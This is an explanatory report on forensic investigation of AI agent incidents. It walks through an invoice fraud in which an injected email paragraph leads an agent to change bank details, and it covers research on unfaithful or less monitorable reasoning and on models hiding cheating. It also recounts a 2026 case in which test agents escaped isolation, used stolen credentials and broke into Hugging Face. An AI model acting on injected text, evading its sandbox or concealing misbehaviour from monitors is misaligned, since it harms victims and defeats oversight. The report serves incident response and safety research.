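The quickest way to stop an agent is to end its process and wipe the machine, which also destroys anything that existed only there. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, calls AI infrastructure "ephemeral, often unlogged" in the abstract of a talk for a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency. NIST has a general guide to incident response and plans to add guidance on attacks against AI systems and, separately, on misuse and malfunction. The invoice case seems to need both kinds of new guidance.

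SC Media lists six things to collect before the system's state changes. A good trace already contains most of them, such as the context and the log of actions, but responders may still have to follow the effects on other systems and take a snapshot of the configuration. Goli recommends a tested procedure to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel its queued actions. For the invoice company, a sensible order would be:

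1. Revoke the agent's access at the bank and in the accounting system, and cancel any queued payments. This works even if the harness no longer responds.
2. Pause the agent and disconnect its machine from the network, but leave the machine switched on so that its memory survives.
3. Copy the context, logs, stored memory and configuration to a place the agent can't write to, and send a digest of the copy to someone outside the company.
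4. Ask the bank and the email provider to preserve their own records.
5. Shut the agent down and repair the damage. Staff should correct the bank details in a new version of the supplier record, so that the fraudulent version remains available.

In step 1, staff may cut off the wrong agent if several agents share an account or pass work to each other. SC Media suggests a drill in which staff pick any credential in use and check whether the system can show, within two minutes, the whole chain from a person to the acting agent.

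Removing what an agent left on other sites can also destroy evidence, so responders need to save a copy first. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. In the main run, the agent had already edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the public page alone would have misled an investigator, but AISI still had the transcript.

A company could start containment automatically, but at 1% precision it would shut down an agent on a false alarm a thousand times a day. Holding a single payment is much less disruptive than stopping the agent, so the company can tolerate more false alarms with automatic holds. If it checked only high-impact calls, it would have about thirty holds a day. When a hold involves a payment, a clerk could phone the supplier, using a number that didn't come from the email, before releasing the money.

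## How are an agent's actions reconstructed after an incident?

If nobody phones the supplier in time, the company may learn of the fraud only when the supplier asks for its money, perhaps three weeks later. An investigator then works through six steps:

1. Preserve the records that will disappear soonest.
2. Decide which runs, accounts and dates to examine.
3. Merge the records into one timeline.
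4. Find the program and the person behind each action.
5. Trace causes backwards from the harm, then effects forwards from the cause.
6. Test the possible explanations against each other.

The steps overlap in practice. For example, a forward trace that turns up a second stolen payment sends the investigator back to step 2.

### Preserving the evidence and setting the scope

Three weeks after the payment, the agent's process has ended and its memory is gone, so the urgent task is to stop scheduled deletions, which could erase the company's own traces and stored text as well as records held by the bank, the email provider and the model provider. The company should also ask for continued access to the exact model version, because the provider may withdraw it, and a rerun on its successor is evidence only about the successor. The investigator should take a digest of every copy before working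 on it.

Investigators start with the one payment and run they are certain about, then do a few simple searches to see whether the scope has to grow. Searching for the attachment's digest finds every other run that had the same text in its context, and searching for the new account number finds other payments to the thief. The accounting system's history shows which other bank details the agent changed. A digest search misses an email with one altered word, so it helps to search the stored text for the account number too.

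### One timeline, and a name for each action

The harness, the accounting system and the bank each have their own clock, so the investigator has to correct for the differences before merging their logs. The investigator can measure the difference between two clocks from a request and its reply. Suppose the harness sent the payment order at 09:14:07.318 and got the receipt at 09:14:07.918, but the bank's log records the order arriving at 09:14:05.618. The order must have arrived between the two harness times, so the bank's clock is 1.7 to 2.3 seconds slow. The investigator can shift the bank's other entries from that morning by the same amount. If a harness event and a bank event are less than 0.6 seconds apart after this correction, the investigator may not be able to tell from the timestamps which came first.

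The investigator then has to link each entry on the timeline to a program and a person. For event 4, the accounting system may have recorded only the account that made the change. If it also stored the trace identifier, the investigator can find the run, and from there the clerk whose standing instruction the agent was following. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record how an agent got access to each tool, since it may have used the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself. If a clerk shares the agent's account, the investigator also needs a matching tool call in the harness log to show that the agent made the change.

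### Backwards from the payment

Backward tracing over a dependency graph comes from the investigation of computer break-ins. In 2003, researchers at the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a program that logs events in which one object on a computer affects another. For instance, a process that reads a file depends on that file, and a file depends on the process that wrote it. The administrator picks something known to be wrong, such as a suspicious process, as the graph's starting point. BackTracker then reads the log from end to beginning and keeps an event only if it affected something already in the graph early enough to have influenced that starting point.

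To reconstruct one attack on a decoy machine, the researchers started from a suspicious process and followed the graph back through a downloaded archive and a command shell to the web server the attacker had used to get in. Logging added 9% to the running time and produced 1.2 GB a day on a workload that made heavy use of the operating system.

The same procedure works on the invoice run if the harness recorded which data each event used. The investigator starts from the payment to the wrong account.

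| Event, in reverse order | Did it affect something already in the graph? | What joins the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Bank receipt | No, it came after the payment | Nothing |
| 7. Payment call | Yes, the payment | The model's payment request and the result of the policy check |
| 6. Policy check | Yes, the result of the check | The supplier record as it was at event 6 |
| 5. Second model call | Yes, the payment request | The context at event 5 |
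| 4. Supplier record changed | Yes, the supplier record and the context | The model's request to change the record |
| 3. Model call | Yes, the request to change the record | The context at event 3 |
| 2. Email fetched | Yes, the context | The email and its attachment |
| 1. Task received | Yes, the context | The clerk's standing instruction |

This run is so short that only the receipt drops out. In a log of a thousand runs, most of the other runs would drop out too, because they never touched this supplier record or this context. The time limit removes more events. If a clerk edited the supplier record at noon, that edit can't have affected a payment at 09:14, so the search ignores it and everything that led to it.

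BackTracker treats a whole application as one object, so its graph doesn't show which of the files a program read affected what the program wrote. Model calls pose the same problem, so the graph includes every segment of the context at event 3 as a possible cause. The trace narrows a day's log to a short list of possible causes, but it doesn't show which of them affected the output.

### Forwards from the email

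A forward trace applies the same rule forward in time and keeps everything the suspected cause could have affected. In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, King, Mao and colleagues traced both the events that led to an alert and those that resulted from it, across several computers.

For the invoice company, the forward trace from the email covers other runs that read it and any memory entry the agent wrote afterwards. The forward trace from the altered supplier record may matter more, because a clerk who paid the same supplier by hand the following week would also have used the thief's account number. That payment wouldn't appear in any agent's log, and a backward trace from the 4,800 euros wouldn't find it.

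Forward traces grow quickly because everything the agent did after event 2 depends in some way on a context that contained the email. The investigator can limit the work by starting with actions that changed something outside the agent.

### Four explanations for one payment

Li and colleagues point out that the same file deletion may result from a user's request or from poisoned text, and that investigators can't tell which from records of low-level events alone. The change of bank details has at least four possible explanations.

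| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The context at event 3 contains outside text that asks for the change and gives the new account number | The context has no such text |
| Model error | Nothing in the context asks for a change, or the number belongs to another supplier | The attachment contains both the request and the number |
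| Wrong supplier record | The accounting system's history has the wrong account before event 4 | The supplier confirms earlier payments to the old account |
| Authorised change | The clerk approved the change, or the supplier confirms that it moved banks | There is no approval, and the supplier denies having moved |

With complete records, the invoice case is fairly easy. The attachment contains the request and the number, the old account was correct until event 4, nobody approved the change, and the supplier still uses its old bank. More than one explanation can also apply. If a clerk had read the same email and approved the change, the records would show both an injection and an approval, and investigators would have to examine how the clerk checks such requests.

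If the company didn't keep the context of event 3, the accounting system's history and a phone call to the supplier can still rule out a wrong record and a genuine move to a new bank. Whether the investigator can distinguish injection from model error depends on what other records survive. If the email provider still has the message, the investigator can compare the account number in it with the one the agent used. A match over 18 digits is practically never a coincidence, so the number must have come from this email or from something else that contained it, such as a memory entry or an earlier email from the same thief.

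The email alone doesn't show what the model read. The harness may have removed the paragraph when it extracted the text, in which case the request came from somewhere else. If the email is gone too, the investigator has a tool call with an unexplained number and can't tell whether an injection or a model mistake caused it. The question is then undecidable, in Nian and colleagues' terms.

### Running event 3 again with one change

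Even with the full context, the records show only that the paragraph was there and that the account number matches. To find out whether the paragraph made the difference, the investigator can use counterfactual replay, which means repeating a step with one input changed:

1. Restore the context of event 3, with the same model version, settings and tool definitions.
2. Connect the harness to a simulated accounting system, so that the experiment can't change real bank details.
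3. Run the model call many times and count how often the model asks to change the bank details.
4. Replace the paragraph with a harmless one of similar length, leave everything else alone, and count again.

One run with the paragraph and one without it is weak evidence of the paragraph's effect, because random sampling and rounding make the output vary. Suppose the model outputs the request for the change in 70% of runs with the paragraph and 5% of runs without it. A single pair of runs shows the expected pattern, with the request appearing only when the paragraph is present, only $0.70 \times 0.95 = 66.5\%$ of the time. In most of the other cases, neither run produces the request, and the paragraph looks harmless. A single pair can also wrongly implicate the paragraph. If the model output the request in half of all runs regardless of the paragraph, one pair in four would still show the expected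 pattern.

Twenty runs of each kind are much more informative. If the model asks for the change in 14 runs with the paragraph and 1 without it, the rates differ by 65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43 to 87 points. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the true rates with and without the paragraph, then among the runs that had the paragraph and ended in a change, the share that wouldn't have done so without it is at least

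$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.70 - 0.05}{0.70} \approx 93\%$$

The rates found by replaying describe runs of this kind, which include the original run only if the conditions are the same. The rates may have changed if the provider has since changed its own system prompt. If nobody kept the context, the investigator has to guess at it for the replay.

Replaying the rest of the run is harder because the recorded results of events 4 to 8 no longer apply if the model doesn't request the change at event 3. The simulated tools then have to supply new results, and mistakes in the simulation can affect the outcome.

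### System, contextual and cognitive factors

A company can know that the paragraph caused the payment and still not know what to repair. Ezell and colleagues divide their three kinds of cause into narrower ones and match each to the records that would help test it.

| Factor | What it includes | Records that help test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, training methods, the system prompt, the harness | Documentation, change logs, logs of the harness's parts |
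| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | The user's prompt, outside text, tool versions, tool state and errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action | The model's reasoning text, its outputs and its tool calls |

The model's reasoning text and outputs can help with all three kinds. A list of tool errors, by contrast, helps only with contextual factors.

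Each of the four cognitive failures suggests a different hypothesis about event 3. The model may have overlooked the label "external, unverified" (observation) or treated a sentence in a document as an order (understanding). It may have identified the risk and gone ahead without asking the clerk (decision-making), or it may have planned to put the invoice on hold and then called the wrong tool (execution). Ezell and colleagues use these categories to classify behaviour and don't claim that a model has a humanlike mind.

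Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information was enough to identify a system factor, since the software neither filtered the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, and a contextual factor, the email itself. It wasn't enough to determine the cognitive error. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the activity logs, the reasoning text and the history of Copilot's defences, including the fix.

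They ask developers to keep the following so that investigators can get it on request:

- The complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, with times and identifiers.
- A change log for every model version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and harness code.
- For each tool, what the agent tried to do, what came back, the instructions the agent had, and the tool's state before, during and after.

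For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same model version and runtime environment, which a replay requires. A change log alone may not be enough to identify the cause, as OpenAI found with its overly flattering GPT-4o update.

### Can a program find the step that went wrong?

Reading a long transcript takes hours, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that need research. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure.

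The correct answer is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, $\tau$ is the original run, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, then the answer is

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Language models correctly identified the agent responsible in at most 53.5% of failures and the step where the error occurred in at most 14.2%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, the best score for identifying the step was 8.8%.

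*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 148 traces from research and coding tasks, stored in a format based on OpenTelemetry instead of as plain conversations. Four annotators marked 841 errors in the traces, an average of 5.7 per trace. A model must give each error's location and type, such as a wrong choice of tool or an invented tool output. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right only 11% of the time.

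Scores have improved considerably since then, but unevenly. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs an open model over the transcript, extracts the model's internal values at each step, and trains a small network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the cause. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards and forwards through the dependencies between steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a strong result for FAMAS, a method that doesn't use a language model. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds another benchmark, TraceElephant. The table lists the highest exact-step score in these papers, next to the score Jin and colleagues measured for random guessing.

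| Benchmark | Best score for the exact step | Method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 46.0% | *FALAT* | 16% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 41.4% | FAMAS | 6% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 35.7% | *ReCast* | 13% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 27.0% | *ReCast* | 6% |
| AFTraj-2K | 84.1% | *ReCast* | 11% |
| Who&When Pro | 91.4% | *ReCast* | 26% |

Jin and colleagues got the two highest scores after training their system on other runs from the same benchmark. An investigator would need many labelled failures from the company's own agents to do the same. Without such training, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 63.6% on Who&When Pro when it read the runs step by step.

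Who&When Pro also seems easier. *CatchBench* (2026) describes it as 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted errors, and a random guess succeeds about as often as it would in a four-step run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because systems already solve nearly all of them.

Longer runs are still difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports an average of 34.1% for its method, the best in its comparison, on a test suite whose coding runs average about 120 steps. For coding agents, *CodeTracer* (2026) reports F1 scores of 46 to 48%, which account for both missed errors and false alarms.

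### What the scores leave out

High accuracy in locating an agent's failure can come from the way the failures were labelled. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve airline and retail customers. A rule that always names the last step as the point of failure was right 67 to 96% of the time, because most of the failures were cases in which the agent gave up, and the labelling convention places those at the end of the run.

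Naagarajan and Streif also looked for decisive steps by replaying the database. After each change the agent made, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The check doesn't involve the model, so its result doesn't vary between runs. It confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. They propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The methods they tested did not beat it on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

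"The step responsible" can also mean different things. In the invoice run, the earliest step where a correction would have prevented the loss is event 3, where the model asked to change the bank details. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one where the failure becomes unrecoverable. That is event 5, because the agent could have restored the old details until it ordered the payment. Both answers are valid, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *ReCast* considers only the model's actions, so it cannot identify the policy check at event 6, which may be the easiest to fix.

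At these scores, a program is more useful for choosing which steps to read first than for deciding which one caused the failure. On the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant, *ReCast* ranked the right step first 35.7% of the time and in the top five 78.0% of the time. Reading five steps instead of a hundred saves a lot of work, but in about one case in five the investigator still has to read the whole transcript. The investigator can then test the most likely step by replaying it with a correction, which follows Who&When's definition of a decisive error.

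The invoice run would be an easy item in such a benchmark, because the model acted only twice and a random guess would be right half the time. But identifying event 3 would not show the company who wrote the email, whether the supplier had really changed banks, or which other payments went to the same account.

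## Does recorded reasoning show why an agent acted?

Suppose the harness stored the model's reasoning text from event 3, and it includes the sentence "The supplier has moved banks, so I need to update the record before paying." That sentence would seem to explain the change of bank details. How much it explains depends on where the text came from and how closely such text reflects what influences a model.

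### Three kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for three different texts. The examples are invented.

| Text | How it arises | What it might contain for event 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model generates it before the tool call | "Page 2 gives a new bank account. Nobody has verified it, but the invoice is due. Update the record, then pay." |
| Summary | A second model condenses the chain of thought for the customer | "Updating the supplier's details before processing the payment" |
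| Later account | The model answers a question after the run | "I updated the details because the supplier had told us about a new account." |

The summary in the table is accurate, but it leaves out "nobody has verified it", which an investigator would most want to see.

A later account is the weakest of the three. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning tokens drop out of the context between turns of a conversation. If the clerk asks the next morning why the agent changed the account, the model has to work from the visible transcript, and a different model could produce an equally plausible answer from it. The injected paragraph is also still in the context and can influence the answer. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in context if the harness sends it back, but Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, warns that the service may refuse a request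 to reveal internal reasoning in a reply.

### What a customer can store

Most customers can't store the chain of thought in readable form. The OpenAI guide and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe this limit as of June 2026, and the Anthropic guide describes it as of late November.

| Model | Readable text the customer can store | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | A summary | On by default in some older models, off by default in newer ones |
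| GPT models hosted by OpenAI | A summary | The developer has to request it |
| Gemini (Google) | A summary | The developer has to switch it on |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models) | The raw chain of thought | The customer or a hosting company runs the model |

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models won't offer their raw chain of thought for now. Access to Claude's reasoning used to be wider. A January 2026 version of AWS's *Extended thinking* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and that customers could ask their account team for the same from Claude 4 models.

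Some Claude models also write short progress notes for the person watching the agent. When reasoning summaries are switched on, a customer can't tell these notes from the summaries, so an archive may mix the two.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic also lets customers keep the full reasoning as an encrypted block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that encryption makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's reasoning. Two further restrictions affect investigators directly:

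- On four recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. An outside forensic firm that receives the transcript would have to work through the invoice company's account.
- On some models, a block works only if everything before it is unchanged. An investigator who removes the injected paragraph and replays event 5 would get an error, because the reasoning from event 3 comes after the change. The service can drop that block instead, but then the two versions of the run differ in more than the paragraph.

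The second restriction applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the output. Nobody can simply look up what influenced a model, so researchers plant an influence of their own:

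1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known version of this experiment in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. After a model learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

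Those models are now old, and Young's own tests show how much the result depends on the model. He put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models and got 10,276 switched answers. The acknowledgement rate averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size didn't predict the rate. QwQ and OLMo-3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

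DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its 2025 figure. The increase doesn't show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, a language model that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave a rate of 68.3%, while a method that first searched for keywords gave 98.9%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

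How often models acknowledged a hint also varied widely with the kind of hint. They acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5%. A polite notice about a new bank account is arguably more like the professor's opinion than the stolen answer key.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He interprets the gap as suppression. But the model may have left them out because the prompt told it to select exactly one answer, which gave it little reason to discuss its sources. Either way, a company that stores only the agent's final messages loses most of these mentions.

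The test makes models look less faithful than they are. A model sometimes switches to the hinted option by chance, and its reasoning is then counted as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint it didn't use. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in answers to ordinary questions, for example by checking whether a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

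### When the task is too hard to do without reasoning

A model can answer an easy question without working through it, so the reasoning it writes first may have little effect on the answer. On a hard question, the model needs the written reasoning to reach the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B with the models' internal values. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those values, to predict which of four options the model would finally choose. A separate language model read only the text and reported when the text had indicated an answer. On fairly easy questions, the probe could often predict the final choice near the start of the reasoning, long before the text indicated it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text reader both began near chance and improved together.

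They measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the two improved. From the easier questions to the harder ones, it fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.435 to 0.227 for gpt-oss.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found an important exception in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They gave models thyroid cases to diagnose and removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex. For each case they sampled at least a thousand responses with the detail and a thousand without. They then applied the formula from the replay of event 3 to the two rates of correct diagnoses to calculate the minimum share of correct responses that the detail influenced.

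In the replay, that share was 93%. If the reasoning treated the injected paragraph as a reason in only 40% of the runs that changed the bank details, the paragraph would have influenced at least 53% of those runs without the reasoning showing it.

The researchers kept only thyroid cases that the model almost never diagnosed correctly without reasoning. In the main tests, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses and a field about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never used either one. The model can't have chosen the diagnosis first and made up the reasoning afterwards, because it couldn't reach the diagnosis without reasoning.

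*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows mathematically how this can happen. Let $P$ be the prompt, $T$ the reasoning text, $A$ the output and $B$ the property of the output that a monitor is looking for, such as whether it breaks a rule. $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(T; A \mid P) = I(T; B \mid P) + I(T; A \mid P, B)$$

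If the model needs the reasoning to produce the output, the left side is above zero. But all of that information may be in the last term, which covers everything about the output except the property in question. The reasoning can then contain a detailed account of how the agent processed an invoice but no information about whether it broke a rule.

Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes more revealing when the behaviour requires many consecutive reasoning steps. They haven't tested this, but in earlier experiments where the model needed written reasoning, monitors caught the behaviour nearly every time. If they are right, the reasoning behind a long, planned break-in would be more informative than the reasoning at event 3, because copying an account number from an attachment takes hardly any thought. Their own tests covered only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion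 parameters.

### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can predict a given property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Reasoning can leave out many influences and still be monitorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and in some tests the model misbehaved without being detected.

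OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no evidence of coded reasoning. But the system card, in a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decline in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

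The overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flagging system reads the reasoning, part of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought.

Some researchers worry more about later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several experts feared that other companies would extend the design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

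### How much weight the text deserves

The case for reasoning text is that it comes closer to a motive than anything else in an ordinary log. The model writes it before acting, so it can't be an excuse invented after seeing the damage. It can also be very explicit. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", and investigators relied on raw reasoning again in August 2026.

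Recorded reasoning may not show why an agent acted, because training shapes that text along with everything else the model produces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training a model to reason briefly can remove information a monitor needs, even if the answers stay just as good. Ezell and colleagues also warn that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports better predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks after training for that purpose. An investigator therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model version holds for the next.

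Someone holding either position can treat a stated reason as much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose the investigator considers it equally likely that the paragraph did or didn't cause the change, and that the reasoning would cite the paragraph in 70% of runs where it was the cause, roughly Young's average, and in 5% of runs where it wasn't. A citation then raises the probability that the paragraph was the cause to 93%, while silence lowers it to 24%. With a model that acknowledges influences only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, a citation still raises the probability to 83%, but silence lowers it only to 44%. The 5% is a guess, and a higher figure would make a citation weaker evidence.

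### What can corroborate it

Recorded reasoning is easiest to check against the agent's actions. If the reasoning cites page 2 of the attachment, the account number in the tool call should match the one on that page. If it describes comparing the new account with the supplier's file, the trace should contain a call that opened the file. A mismatch shows that the reasoning is wrong about at least one step, so the investigator should be more careful with the rest.

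Repeated runs can show that the paragraph influences the model even if the reasoning never mentions it. They also let the investigator count how often this model cites the paragraph when acting on it, which is a better basis for the calculation above than an average over other models. But as Bürger and colleagues point out, such experiments can't establish whether the influence affected any single response.

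The model's internal activity provides evidence that doesn't depend on how its reasoning is worded. Boppana and colleagues used a probe to predict the model's answer from this activity. Backtracking and sudden realisations in the text appeared almost only in responses where the predicted answer also shifted sharply, which suggests that those passages reflected real uncertainty. A similar probe might indicate whether the model was treating the attachment as an instruction, but it would first have to be trained on many labelled examples, and the probe in the study only had to choose between four answers. Even then, it would show only that the model contained certain information, not that this information caused the action.

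Probing also requires the weights, so only the provider, or someone it trusts, can probe a closed model. To recompute the internal values at event 3, the provider needs the exact context and the full reasoning. The company should therefore store the encrypted blocks even though it can't read them, and turn on summaries that its staff can read in the meantime.

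## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about after-the-fact investigation?

Investigators had to use most of these methods in the summer of 2026, after agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass the test.

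Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated using its own records. OpenAI also let in three outsiders: two from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details and on the agents' motive.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI describes three alerts, with times in UTC.

| Alert | Trigger | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
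|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan for open network ports in the research environment | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had gone down late on 4 July | An unauthorised user and other signs that someone had administrator access | Took the installation offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
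| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory's accounts | A link to ExploitGym and, a day later, to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The responders on 27 June understood fairly well what was going on. They had found the message board and the route into the network, but they didn't consider either serious enough to stop the run. Agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before, and the responders would probably have found them by checking the list of administrators.

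On 5 July OpenAI treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server. It reports that its incident response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or its significance, even though responders had described the board eight days earlier. OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

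OpenAI describes no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack ended and concerned different agent activity, inside OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began to stop the runs, agents gained control of a machine that Artifactory ran on and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents' reasoning was often explicit, but it is easier to detect an incident when one already knows what happened. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after a page unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, staff would have had to pause the run after the alert of 27 June, because the alarm was genuine.

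### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared an Artifactory credential by design, so investigators couldn't tell from the access log alone which agent had made a request. OpenAI doesn't say how much this slowed its responders. It removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents could still use parts of the rebuilt service without logging in, which leaves even less information to identify them.

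The messages contained names that the agents had made up for themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident once they had nearly all the transcripts and could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The agents also had trouble with impersonation and eventually devised a way to sign their messages. A separate credential for each agent would have given investigators much of this information about authorship from the start.

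An investigator who relied only on the accounts and addresses in records outside OpenAI could have suspected the wrong people, because the agents used other people's credentials. They found Hugging Face users' access tokens on the public internet and used them, so an access log for those requests would list customers uninvolved in the attack. They also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and relayed traffic through a rented machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider.

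### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists this contact under 16 July.

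On 20 July OpenAI's responders went through files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, and the two companies discovered three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
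- So had the same Organization 1 account.

The matching credentials alone were weak evidence. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were already public, so a different attacker could have had them too. The login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked before the agents found it. The hostname is probably the strongest of the three matches because it belonged to an internal OpenAI service. All three would be very unlikely to match in unrelated incidents.

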